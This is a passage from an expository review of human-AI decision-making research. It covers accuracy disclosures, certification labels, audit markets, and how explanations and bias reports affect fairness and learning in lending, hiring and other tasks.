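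Stated accuracy sometimes still affected how much people followed the model after the first 20 cases. If the model had scored 100% on those cases, people followed it more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. If it had scored 55%, the difference between 60% and 90% had no detectable effect, but the difference between 50% and 90% did.

People were probably giving too much weight to a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 70% or lower, or 90% or higher, in about two out of five batches of 20 cases. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 cases. Someone who knew a model had got 450 of those right should hardly have changed her estimate of its accuracy after it got 16 of 20 new cases right, if the new cases were like the old ones. Combining the two results gives 466 of 520, or 89.6%.

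When new cases differ from the ones used in testing, as they often do, a user's own experience with the model may be a better guide than the test results. A bank that buys a model tested on another country's borrowers has good reason to watch how it performs on its own borrowers. Yin and colleagues recommend telling people how uncertain a score from a few cases is, so that they don't reject an accurate model after a poor start.

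People followed the model more often after seeing its score, even when the score was worse than the stated accuracy. Agreement rose in the groups that had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model, and the screen also showed participants whether they had. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compare the model's score with their own. If so, a loan officer who learns from an audit that a model is right 80% of the time still needs to know whether she would do better herself. Yin and colleagues propose having people try the task alone before they use the model, so that they can judge their own ability.

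The experiments measured stated trust and reliance, and the paper does not report whether people's final predictions became more accurate. More reliance would probably have helped here because the model was better than nearly everyone, so the 95% figure may have led to better decisions than the 60% figure. If the model had been worse than its users, a flattering figure would probably have made their decisions worse.

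An overall accuracy figure can help people choose when to follow the AI, as it did in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, even though it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

### Certification labels

A label contains even less information. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) studied the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services in general. Auditors check a service against 35 criteria in four areas: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. A company must fix any problems the auditors find before displaying the label.

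The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, a sample that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each survey participant chose one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes scenario, such as a medical diagnosis. They rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it, before and after learning that it had the label.

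In the high-stakes scenarios, average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 and willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61. The increases were smaller in the low-stakes scenarios, from 67 to 73 for trust and from 72 to 76 for willingness. But everyone rated the same scenarios twice and answered questions about the label in between, so some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed the researchers expected it.

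de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, reduced this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In three studies, labels increased both trust and the intention to use an AI system. The largest study had 846 participants, mostly living in Britain. On a seven-point scale, trust in the system's competence averaged 5.06 with a label and 4.27 without one, and intention to use it averaged 4.04 and 3.40.

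An earlier study of 232 people, many of them students, found much larger effects. The same label raised the intention to use a hiring system by about 2.5 points, compared with about 0.6 in the larger study. The larger study's estimate deserves more weight because its sample was closer to the general population, although it also covered other kinds of AI system. In the smaller study, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI produced about half a point more trust than one without the list, though neither label included information on how well the system met the requirements.

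de Almeida and colleagues use the word "adoption" in their subtitle, but they measured intentions, with statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future." MyJob was a fictional system that evaluated job applications, and participants imagined themselves as applicants. In reality, the employer usually decides whether to use such a system. The study therefore measures how acceptable people find an AI that judges them, and it can't show whether a recruiter would follow its recommendations more often. Scharowski and colleagues also asked people about imagined scenarios and did not observe any decisions made with AI advice.

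If labels make people follow a model's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, they will raise accuracy when the model is usually right and lower it when the model is usually wrong. Labels can't help a recruiter spot the wrong recommendations, because the label is the same for every applicant.

Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed similarly worried that a label without accuracy figures could produce "blind trust". One wanted to know whether an AI was right 99% of the time or only 80%. The label's wording could also mislead users. They could easily take "reliability", one of its four areas, to mean that the AI's answers are usually right, but the researchers' example is about keeping the service running.

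A pass label also can't warn people about a bad product, because users can't tell whether a service without the label failed the audit or never applied. Labels with several grades could solve this. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested labels with a low, middle or high grade for data security and privacy. The 102 participants rated their trust in two imaginary products, a smart fridge and a voice assistant.

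Participants trusted products with higher grades more and were willing to pay more for them. Written labels produced more trust than graphical ones, but people would pay more for a better grade when the label was graphical. Participants trusted products without a label about as much as products with a middle grade, so a low grade can reduce trust, which a pass label can't do directly. But the grades were about data protection, so even a high one would not mean that a voice assistant gives correct answers. Pfeuffer measured trust, anxiety and acceptable prices, but participants didn't buy or use the products.

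### When buyers choose among models

How people treat unlabeled products also affects what companies disclose. Economists have long argued that sellers will voluntarily reveal the quality of their products if buyers can verify it and disclosure costs nothing. The best seller publishes its results, so buyers assume that the silent sellers are worse. The next-best seller then has a reason to publish too, and so on, until only the worst stay silent.

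This argument works only if buyers treat a missing grade as a bad sign. Pfeuffer's participants treated it as a sign of average quality, so a company would do better to hide a low grade. De Almeida and colleagues found some support for the economists' assumption. People trusted the competence of an unlabelled system about 0.3 points less if they had also evaluated a labelled one. But the researchers had told them that the system had no label, which companies rarely tell buyers.

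*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied people's choices in a simulated market. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could make the decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were "lemons", the economists' word for products whose defects buyers can't see.

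The researchers varied how many lemons the market contained and how much they told participants about the systems. Some participants got no information about individual systems. Others saw each system's accuracy score but not its data quality score, which represented how well the system would work on new cases. A system could therefore look accurate and still be a lemon. Another group, in the market with the most lemons, saw both scores.

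Without disclosure, people delegated too little when lemons (bad AI systems) were rare and too much when they were common, and they improved only slightly over the ten rounds. Seeing accuracy scores did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them pick better systems. Their results improved substantially in markets with few or a moderate number of lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The benefit was smaller when lemons were most common, because more of the systems with good accuracy scores were bad.

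This is better evidence about audit results than the label studies provide, because participants chose between systems and Erlei and colleagues measured how those choices turned out. A researcher who looked only at the delegation rate, or how often people used AI, would have wrongly concluded that disclosure had no effect.

Even with full information, people did not make the best use of the AI systems. In the group that saw both scores, participants avoided the lemons and could choose systems that were right 90% of the time. Yet they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to such systems and lost about 20% of what they could have gained by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may dislike taking risks. The speed-dating experiments suggest that they may instead not have known how much worse they would do alone, since the disclosure covered the systems' accuracy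 but not their own.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that designers should make disclosure easy to act on rather than complete. They note that people with partial information in the market with the fewest lemons did as well as people with full information in the market with the most. But this comparison could equally support complete disclosure, since full information seems to have made up for a much worse market. They tested full disclosure only where lemons were most common, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it would help in markets with fewer lemons.

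The participants also gave up all control over a decision when they delegated it, whereas a doctor or loan officer usually sees the model's answer and can reject it. We can therefore learn more from the experiment about which model people choose than about how they use its advice.

### Full audit reports

There is least evidence about the people who most need audits, such as a hospital manager deciding whether to buy a diagnostic model. Participants in the experiments above saw one or two scores, a short warning or a label. None of the experiments gave a full audit report to someone making a real decision about buying or deploying an AI system. In 2023, Scharowski and colleagues wrote that research had paid little attention to communicating audit results to the public, because developers write most documentation for experts and regulators. But studies of the public can't show how well those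 experts use the documentation.

A professional buyer could do better than these participants because she has more time, can question the seller and can test the model on her own hospital's patients. But she could also make the opposite mistake and read only the headline figures. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ryan Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between imaginary models for predicting reoffending. People paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the model and its stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant. A buyer who read an audit report this way could miss that the developer had trained the model on patients very different from her hospital's.

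The doctors who use the model may never see the audit report, even if someone else reads it carefully. The woodpecker warnings appeared beside the cases they described. A similar weakness described on page 40 of a report will help a doctor only if somebody tells her about it, preferably on the screen where she makes the diagnosis.

Public grades have changed people's choices in other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades moved customers towards cleaner restaurants and led restaurants to improve. Public ratings of healthcare providers also influenced patients, but they gave providers a reason to avoid patients who might hurt their scores. Sellers of AI could similarly respond to audits by improving their models or by tuning them to score well on the audit.

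An audit can also improve decisions without changing how people respond to the model's advice. If a company has to correct a fault before its model receives a label, users get better advice even if they never notice the label. The label experiments could not measure this benefit because they described the same AI system with and without a label.

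## Do explanations and bias reports lead to fairer decisions?

Explanations and bias reports can lower people's opinion of a biased model, but they don't reliably make people's own decisions fairer. In one lending experiment, explanations helped people recognise that a model was biased against women, yet people who saw the explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the model's predictions. Also telling people about the bias roughly undid this harm, but their decisions were no fairer than those of people who saw only the predictions.

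To correct for a model's bias, a loan officer has to notice that it treats women differently, judge this to be unfair, and then make decisions that are less biased than the model's. She can fail at any of these steps. She may notice that the model gives women lower scores and conclude that women must be worse borrowers. Or she may think the model is unfair but not know which of the women it rejected would have repaid.

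Researchers also measure fairness in different ways. *Demographic parity* compares approval rates between groups. If an officer approves 40% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.67, and US anti-discrimination guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem. Other measures compare error rates. An officer can improve on either kind of measure without making better decisions overall, as the experiments below show.

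### Direct and proxy bias

A model has a *direct bias* if it uses a protected trait, such as gender or race, against people. It has a *proxy bias* if it uses an input that seems neutral but is closely related to the trait.

Suppose a bank removes gender from its data but keeps each applicant's university. If women in its records repaid late more often than men, a model trained on those records can learn to mark down graduates of women's colleges. A faithful explanation of one such graduate's rejection would list "Bryn Mawr College" among the reasons. A loan officer who doesn't know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college will see nothing wrong. If the model used gender directly, the explanation would list "female", which is much harder to miss.

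### Explanations and disclosure in one lending experiment

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested both kinds of bias. They asked 350 people recruited online to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each person judged 20 applicants in two rounds of ten. The applications came from a real lending website, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented gender or university.

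All participants saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. In each round, it predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay, a female-to-male ratio of 0.67. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, which the model used directly, while others saw the applicant's university instead. About three-fifths of all participants also saw a feature-attribution chart explaining the prediction.

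Between the rounds, all participants learned that the model had failed the 0.8 test. Some of those who saw universities also got a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. The rest read only that models can discriminate through proxies, with an example from hiring.

The table shows how each treatment changed people's agreement that the AI was fair across genders (on a scale from 1 to 5), the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI, and the ratio of women's approval rate to men's in people's own decisions. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

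| Treatment | Bias | Fairness rating | Cited unfairness | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | Direct | −0.89* | +33 points* | −0.13* |
| Explanations alone | Proxy | +0.11 | −3 points | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | Direct | −0.29 | +10 points | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | Proxy | −0.21 | +4 points | +0.04 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, no explanations | Proxy | −0.42* | +16 points* | +0.06 |
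| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | Direct | −0.01 | +7 points | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | Proxy | −0.43* | +3 points | +0.10* |
| Bias and college link disclosed to people with explanations | Proxy | −0.66* | +22 points* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | Direct | −1.01* | +47 points* | +0.01 |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | Proxy | −0.27* | −4 points | −0.03 |
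| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | Proxy | −0.46* | +15 points* | +0.03 |

When the model used gender directly, explanations made people much more likely to call it unfair. But they also lowered the approval rate for women by 13 percentage points and hardly changed the rate for men. Each person judged five women in a round, so this is about two extra rejections for every three participants. When the model used universities, explanations lowered women's approval rate by 7 points, and people did not rate the model less fair.

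Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without explanations, participants judged the colleges by what they knew, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, they tended to adopt the model's opinion. They wrote that applicants from mixed colleges had gone to a good college and that applicants from women's colleges hadn't, although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. The explanation gave people a reason for a rejection they might otherwise have questioned. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment on rental housing bids, by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin, in which explanations also made people's decisions less fair.

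Telling people about the bias without giving them explanations did not significantly change their decisions, and it changed their opinion of the model only if they also learned which colleges were women's colleges. These groups had only about 50 people each, and all the estimated changes in decisions were towards equality, so a modest benefit is quite possible.

When the bias worked through universities, disclosure clearly made decisions more equal among people who saw explanations. It looks more effective for this group partly because explanations had first made their decisions less equal, lowering the approval ratio by 0.10. Full disclosure raised the ratio by 0.16 in this group and by 0.06 among people without explanations. On these estimates, both groups ended up with about the same ratio.

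That explains the last three rows of the table. People who had seen explanations and disclosures thought worse of the model than people who had seen neither, but their decisions were about equally fair. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend explanations to help people notice direct bias, and explanations with full disclosure to help them notice proxy bias. However, they did not find that the combination made decisions fairer.

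### Why people who saw the bias did not correct it

Some participants knew about the bias and didn't object to it. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Someone who thinks the discrimination is justified may agree that the AI is fair, so the fairness rating can't distinguish these participants from those who never noticed the bias.

Other participants objected but didn't know what to do. One correctly suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but couldn't tell from the charts whether the prediction was biased. Some couldn't remember which colleges were which. Even a participant who remembered had to decide which rejected women to approve, and she couldn't pick out the strongest because she saw the applicants one at a time.

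The scoring also hides some hesitation, because Goyal and colleagues counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model. Many people who recognised the bias against a women's college answered "neutral", which counted as a rejection. A bank officer who hesitated might have asked for more documents.

The effect of disclosure is also uncertain because every participant received some disclosure between the rounds, so there was no comparison group without it. Participants had also just answered a question about whether the AI was fair across genders, which may have been enough to alert them to the problem.

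Fairness and accuracy conflicted in this experiment. The researchers assigned genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time, to imitate biased historical records. Someone who predicted every loan correctly would therefore have had an approval ratio of 0.67, the same as the biased model, and would have failed the 0.8 test.

So it isn't surprising that explanations made people slightly more accurate but their decisions less equal, or that disclosing the proxy bias to people with explanations lowered their accuracy by a point or two. The experiment measured whether people would depart from a pattern in the records, but it couldn't measure whether they had spotted the women the model had misjudged. If a bank's records understate how reliably women repay, departing from the pattern would correct for that, but the bank would need better records to know.

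### When the highlighted words look sensible

An explanation may also reassure people about a biased model because the inputs it highlights look relevant. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) studied this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by giving people identical predictions with different explanations.

In one experiment, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each right answer. The AI made mistakes that followed stereotypes, labeling some female professors as teachers and some male teachers as professors. A third of the participants saw only the AI's predictions.

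The other participants also saw highlighted words from one of two real models. One model used words related to the jobs, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so the two sets of recommendations were equally biased.

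People rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered words. They also overrode it 4.5 percentage points less often when they saw job-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, where two of the researchers work.

ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that people who saw explanations with job-related words often assumed the AI was free of gender bias, and so overrode it less. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers didn't ask people without explanations about fairness, so the difference in fairness ratings may have arisen because gendered words alarmed people rather than because job-related words reassured them. People who saw job-related words clearly overrode the AI less only when compared with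 those who saw gendered words. They corrected somewhat fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw no explanation, but this could be chance (p = 0.097).

Neither type of explanation made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations based on job-related words and 58.0% with explanations based on gendered words, and the differences were not significant. Always following the AI would have made them right 57% of the time.

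The explanations did change how the mistakes were split between women and men. Without explanations, people wrongly took 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations with gendered words narrowed the gap to 9.7 points, while those with job-related words widened it. The gap in the opposite mistake, taking teachers for professors, changed in the same directions.

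The choice of biographies made it easy for people to halve a gap between men and women without getting more answers right. The AI classified six women as teachers and was right about three of them. A participant could reverse the AI's answer for those six women and follow it for everyone else. She would correct three mistakes and make three new ones, so she would still get 8 of the 14 right. But she would mistake none of the four women professors for teachers, whereas the AI mistook three. The AI never made that mistake about a man, so the gap would fall from 75 points to zero. The gap in the opposite mistake, taking a teacher for a professor, would fall from 75 points to 25. She could do this without reading any of the biographies, as long as she knew each person's gender.

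The real participants behaved similarly, but to a much smaller degree. When they saw gendered words, they were more likely to overrule the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also mistook more male professors for teachers, so the gap narrowed partly because men fared worse. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations shifted the errors around without helping people find them.

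Whether this is an improvement depends on what the decision is for. If a recruiter is advertising professorships, overlooking women professors may do more harm than showing the advertisement to some teachers. A hospital would have much less reason to accept treating the wrong men in order to treat more of the right women.

People who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. But among people who saw gendered words, those who gave low ratings were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Participants rated the AI after making their decisions, so some may have called it unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

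These results also show how a company could make a biased model look fair. It could replace the model's gendered inputs with neutral-looking ones that are closely correlated with them. The explanations would then look better even if the predictions didn't change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite researchers who used such correlations to build misleading explanations. An audit comparing the model's results for men and women would still reveal the bias.

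### Why gendered explanations had opposite effects

Explanations that exposed the use of gender led people to approve fewer women in the lending experiment, but to overrule stereotypes more often in the occupation experiment. The two experiments differed in many ways, so the reason for the difference in results is uncertain.

One likely reason is that the two experiments showed people different information alongside gender. In the lending experiment, gender appeared beside the size of the loan, the applicant's job and other plausible reasons for rejection. One participant who rejected a woman explained that the other negative factors still pointed towards late payment. In the occupation experiment, people who saw gendered words highlighted saw no job-related words highlighted, so they had little else to justify the AI's answer. Also, "she" is obviously a poor reason to call someone a teacher,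 whereas a layperson may suspect that a lender's data contain some real difference between men and women.

If this is right, bias will be hardest to resist when it is one of several reasons for a decision. Most explanations of real loan decisions give several reasons.

### Telling people that a model is biased

A bias report can state a conclusion ("this model is biased") or show the evidence behind it. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of the two approaches in a series of experiments with more than 1,500 people.

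Participants chose which of two models to invest money with. One gave men and women the same return, and the other gave a higher return on average but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. In the main experiment, participants saw each model's past returns for men and women, as text or a bar chart, and made 48 such choices.

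Participants chose the fair model more often when they read the figures as text. Gaba and colleagues had expected this, because written numbers make it easier to work out a difference, while bars draw attention to the largest value. Participants also tolerated more bias when investing for themselves than for a client, and women chose the fair model more often than men did.

Calling a model biased affected people's choices more than showing them its biased record. People were less likely to choose a model labeled biased even if it was the fairer of the two. They may follow the label without checking it against the figures, so if an auditor labels the wrong model, users may end up with the more biased one.

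In the lending experiment, by contrast, telling people that the model had failed a fairness test had little effect unless they also had explanations. The reason may be that the tasks differed. The investors could avoid the bias with one decision, by choosing another model, while the people judging loans had to keep using the biased model and correct it case by case. This suggests that a bias report is more useful to the manager who chooses a model than to the officer who works with it, if a fairer model is available.

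The investment game can't show that a label makes people treat others more fairly, because participants were deciding where to put money and some could gain by choosing the fair model. In the example above, a man investing for himself earns 50% from the fair model and 40% from the biased one, so he may choose the fair model out of self-interest. Gaba and colleagues reversed which gender the biased model favoured half the time, which balances this incentive across participants but doesn't reveal anyone's motive.

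### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

People also bring their own biases to these decisions, and they are often slow to see them. In experiments that Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge published in *PNAS* in 2024, participants made decisions and then judged either how biased those decisions were or how biased an algorithm trained on them was.

People saw more bias in decisions attributed to the algorithm than in their own choices, even when the decisions were the same. They were also more likely to correct decisions they believed the algorithm had made. Presumably, people find it easier to admit that an algorithm is biased than to admit that they are.

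An organisation could apply these results by training a model on a manager's past hiring decisions and asking her to audit it. She might find a preference for younger applicants that she would have denied if accused of it. But the results don't show whether correcting decisions attributed to an algorithm would lead her to treat the next older applicant more fairly. To find out, researchers would have to compare her later decisions with those of managers who had not done the exercise.

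The same tendency could also do harm. An officer who readily sees bias in a model but not in herself may overrule a fair recommendation and replace it with her own biased judgement.

### Choosing not to look

The experiments on loans and occupations showed people explanations whether or not they wanted them. At work, people may have to click a button to see an explanation, and a loan officer may have reasons not to click it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with decisions about real $10,000 loans from a private American lender.

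Participants acted as loan officers and considered two borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as high risk. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. Overriding the AI is closer to a fairer decision than rating it is, because an override could get a real borrower a loan. But it doesn't show that participants had identified a good borrower whom the AI had misjudged.

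Chan's *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see risk scores for loans when they had the option, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants earned more if the loans were repaid, as a lender would, while others received the same pay whatever happened. Those paid like lenders were more likely than the others to look at the scores. When Chan drew attention to fairness auditing, they were also about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

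People with money at stake might skip an explanation for innocent reasons, such as thinking the score tells them all they need or disliking extra reading. Chan tested for such reasons by removing race and gender from the borrowers' descriptions. According to the experiment's advance plan, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), some participants instead learned whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even.

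In Chan's experiment, people paid like lenders were more likely than neutrally paid people to skip explanations that might mention race and gender. The gap almost vanished when the explanations might mention phone numbers instead. If lender-like pay simply made people impatient with extra information, the gap would have remained, so impatience can't be the main reason for it.

The control also addresses the possibility that people thought race and gender were useless for predicting repayment, since an odd phone number is at least as useless. The remaining explanation is something particular to race and gender. Chan says the behaviour is consistent with wilful ignorance. People who never learn that the AI penalised a woman for her gender can follow its recommendation, keep the likely bonus and still think of themselves as fair. The result doesn't show whether people were protecting their opinion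 of themselves or worrying about what the researcher would think.

This affects how well the laboratory results carry over, because an explanation that changes decisions when everyone has to read it will change fewer when people can skip it, and fewer still if the people who skip it are the ones it would have troubled. A bank that pays its loan officers according to repayments gives them a reason to avoid the explanations. The bank could show the explanations automatically, or have someone with no stake in the loans review them. But showing them automatically also carries a risk, since people in the lending experiment who could not avoid the explanations approved fewer women.

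### Underestimating what an explanation is worth

Chan found a second reason, unrelated to fairness, why people skip explanations. In a separate experiment, participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether this was the cause.

Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because it could show whether the gap had caused the label. If it had, the AI had probably counted a harmless fact against the borrower, and participants could discount its warning. Otherwise, the news about the certificate gave them no reason to discount it.

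But people offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate. They may have felt they already knew what they needed. When the researcher took them through the reasoning step by step, their offers rose by 23.7% instead.

A bank could teach this reasoning to its loan officers, who often have information about an applicant that the model lacks. The training would probably help less with an officer who avoids explanations because they might mention race, since she already has a fair idea of what she would find.

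## What remains after the explanation or the AI is taken away?

People can make better decisions with an AI's help without getting better at the task. In one series of experiments, people learned little from an explanation that came with the answer, and more from one that left them to work out the answer. People can also learn a mistake from a model or its explanation and keep making it after the AI is taken away.

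A loan officer needs her own judgement when the system is down, or when an applicant is unlike any in the model's training data. She also needs it to overrule the model, which is one reason for having her make the final decision.

### The before-and-after test

To separate help from learning, researchers can have people judge some cases unaided, then some with the AI, and then some more unaided. A control group does all three rounds without the AI, because people also improve with practice. Suppose (the figures are invented) that three groups of loan officers get these shares of applications right:

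| Group | Unaided | Middle round | Unaided again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| AI advice alone | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| AI advice with explanations | 70% | 79% | 76% |

In the middle round, officers who get explanations with the advice do one point better than officers who get advice alone. In the last round, officers who had explanations do three points better than the control group, who only practised, so they have learned something. Officers who had advice alone do one point worse than the control group, perhaps because they practised less while the AI was giving them answers. Most of the experiments described so far had no equivalent of the last round, and Haag's meta-analysis left out explanations that people saw only after finishing a task.

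The last round needs new cases, or people may simply remember the answers. The first round matters too, because it measures how well people do before they get help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played the board game Othello with an AI assistant and then solved puzzles without it. One of them typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, played the moves the assistant named, and narrowly won with 33 of the 64 discs. The whole conversation took 68 seconds. On the unaided puzzles, this player averaged 24 discs, while the median participant had 28.5. Letting the assistant choose the moves may have hurt the player's later performance, but a weak player would also ask for every move and then do badly alone. Only a score from before the assisted game could distinguish between these explanations.

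### An explanation without an answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested what people learned about nutrition. Participants saw two meals and said which contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact was used in three questions with different meals. One question measured what the participant already knew, one came with some kind of help, and one measured what the participant had learned.

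The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. In the first experiment, it recommended a meal and gave the relevant fact as its explanation. In the second, people answered before they saw the recommendation and explanation, and could then change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favoured.

Every participant also answered some questions without the AI. After some of these, they learned only whether they had been right. After others, they also read the same kind of explanation that the AI gave.

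Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. Someone who improves from 60% to 74% correct has gained 14 of a possible 40 points, a score of 0.35. If accuracy fell, they divided the drop by the starting score.

| What the AI showed | Learning with the AI | Learning when told right or wrong | Learning when told right or wrong, with an explanation |
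|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three versions of the AI helped people with the question at hand, but people learned more from the AI than from right-or-wrong feedback alone only when it withheld its recommendation. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants (the paper gives their number as both 270 and 300) supported the same conclusions.

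Gajos and Mamykina think people can act on a recommendation without thinking about the explanation that comes with it, but must use the explanation to reach an answer when it is all they have. They took the idea from a navigation experiment by Dey and colleagues, in which people who saw only their position on a map learned more than people who also saw arrows showing when and where to turn.

The second experiment is hard to fit into this account. People who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than from right-or-wrong feedback. This is surprising because answering first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, and so might also make them think about the explanation. Yet people learned a good deal when they answered alone and then read "Correct" or "Not quite" with an explanation, although this also told them the answer. So seeing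 the answer does not always prevent learning. People couldn't be sure that the AI's recommendation was right, because the instructions said that the Meal Assistant was right most of the time but not always, and nobody confirmed its answers. People may pay more attention to an explanation once they know they have made a mistake.

The conclusion comes from comparing separate experiments, each with its own participants. No experiment randomly assigned people to see the explanation with or without the recommendation. Green arrows also pointed to the explanation in the third experiment, but to the recommended meal in the others. The arrows alone may have made people read more carefully.

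The Meal Assistant was always right, which makes the failures to learn in the first two experiments more striking. It also means that nobody knows how the explanation-only version would work with an AI that makes mistakes. The median participant in the first experiment finished in about six minutes, so "learning" here means remembering a fact for a few minutes. People who enjoy hard thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire, learned more from explanations alone than people who don't (0.388 against 0.255).

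A bank would find this design difficult to copy. Knowing that "avocados are a significant source of fat" is nearly enough to tell which of two meals has more fat, but knowing that "the loan equals a year's income" is not enough to decide whether to approve it. The nutrition explanations were also facts about food, whereas most explanations of a credit score are facts about the model, which a loan officer can learn without learning anything about borrowers.

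### Learning the model's weights, or its mistakes

In a study by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), laypeople played an investment game and property experts estimated asking prices for real German flats. Some decided alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw explanations of how much each piece of information had contributed to each prediction. An earlier version of the paper, *Expl(AI)ned*, reports that people who saw the explanations changed the weight they gave each piece of information to match what the explanations showed.

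Their beliefs about which information matters also changed, but unevenly, in a way the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. Suppose an officer already thinks renters are risky. She becomes surer of this when an explanation shows that renting counted against an applicant, but hardly changes her mind when another shows that renting made no difference. After fifty applications she may hold her belief more firmly, even if the explanations as a whole gave her no reason to.

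Beliefs like these can outlast any single decision. They are useful if the model weighs information well. But if the model has learned a bias from the bank's old records, officers who adopt its weights will apply the same bias to cases it never scores, and replacing the model won't remove the bias from their decisions.

An explanation can also be factually wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, *Don't be Fooled*, in which people identified architectural styles with the help of an AI and written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate while they worked with the AI and less able to do the task alone afterwards.

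The later effect is more worrying. If the AI correctly names a building's style but gives a false reason, a person who accepts both gets the answer right, and nobody notices a problem. When she later applies the false reason to another building without the AI, she gets it wrong. A bank that checked only the decisions its officers made with the AI would miss such later mistakes.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that wrong explanations may lower accuracy by changing how much people rely on the AI rather than what they understand. Reliance can't explain poor results after the AI is removed, because people no longer have its advice. It is less clear whether wrong explanations damage what people know or merely fail to teach them. A study would show damage if people who saw wrong explanations did worse than they had at the start, or worse than people who saw no explanations. Doing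 worse than people who saw correct explanations would be consistent with either possibility.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Another way to keep people thinking is to give advice less often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) had 1,096 people estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release. Each person judged 50 defendants and always made a first estimate alone. One group then saw an algorithm's estimate every time, one saw it at random times, and one never saw it. For a fourth group, a program used the case and the person's first estimate to predict whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the person's, and showed it only if so. A fifth group had an ideal version of this program, which used the actual outcomes to determine when to show the algorithm's estimate.

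The final score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When advice appeared | Final score | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.5% |
| At random | 0.755 | 56.8% |
| Always | 0.770 | 58.0% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 62.5% |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 60.6% |

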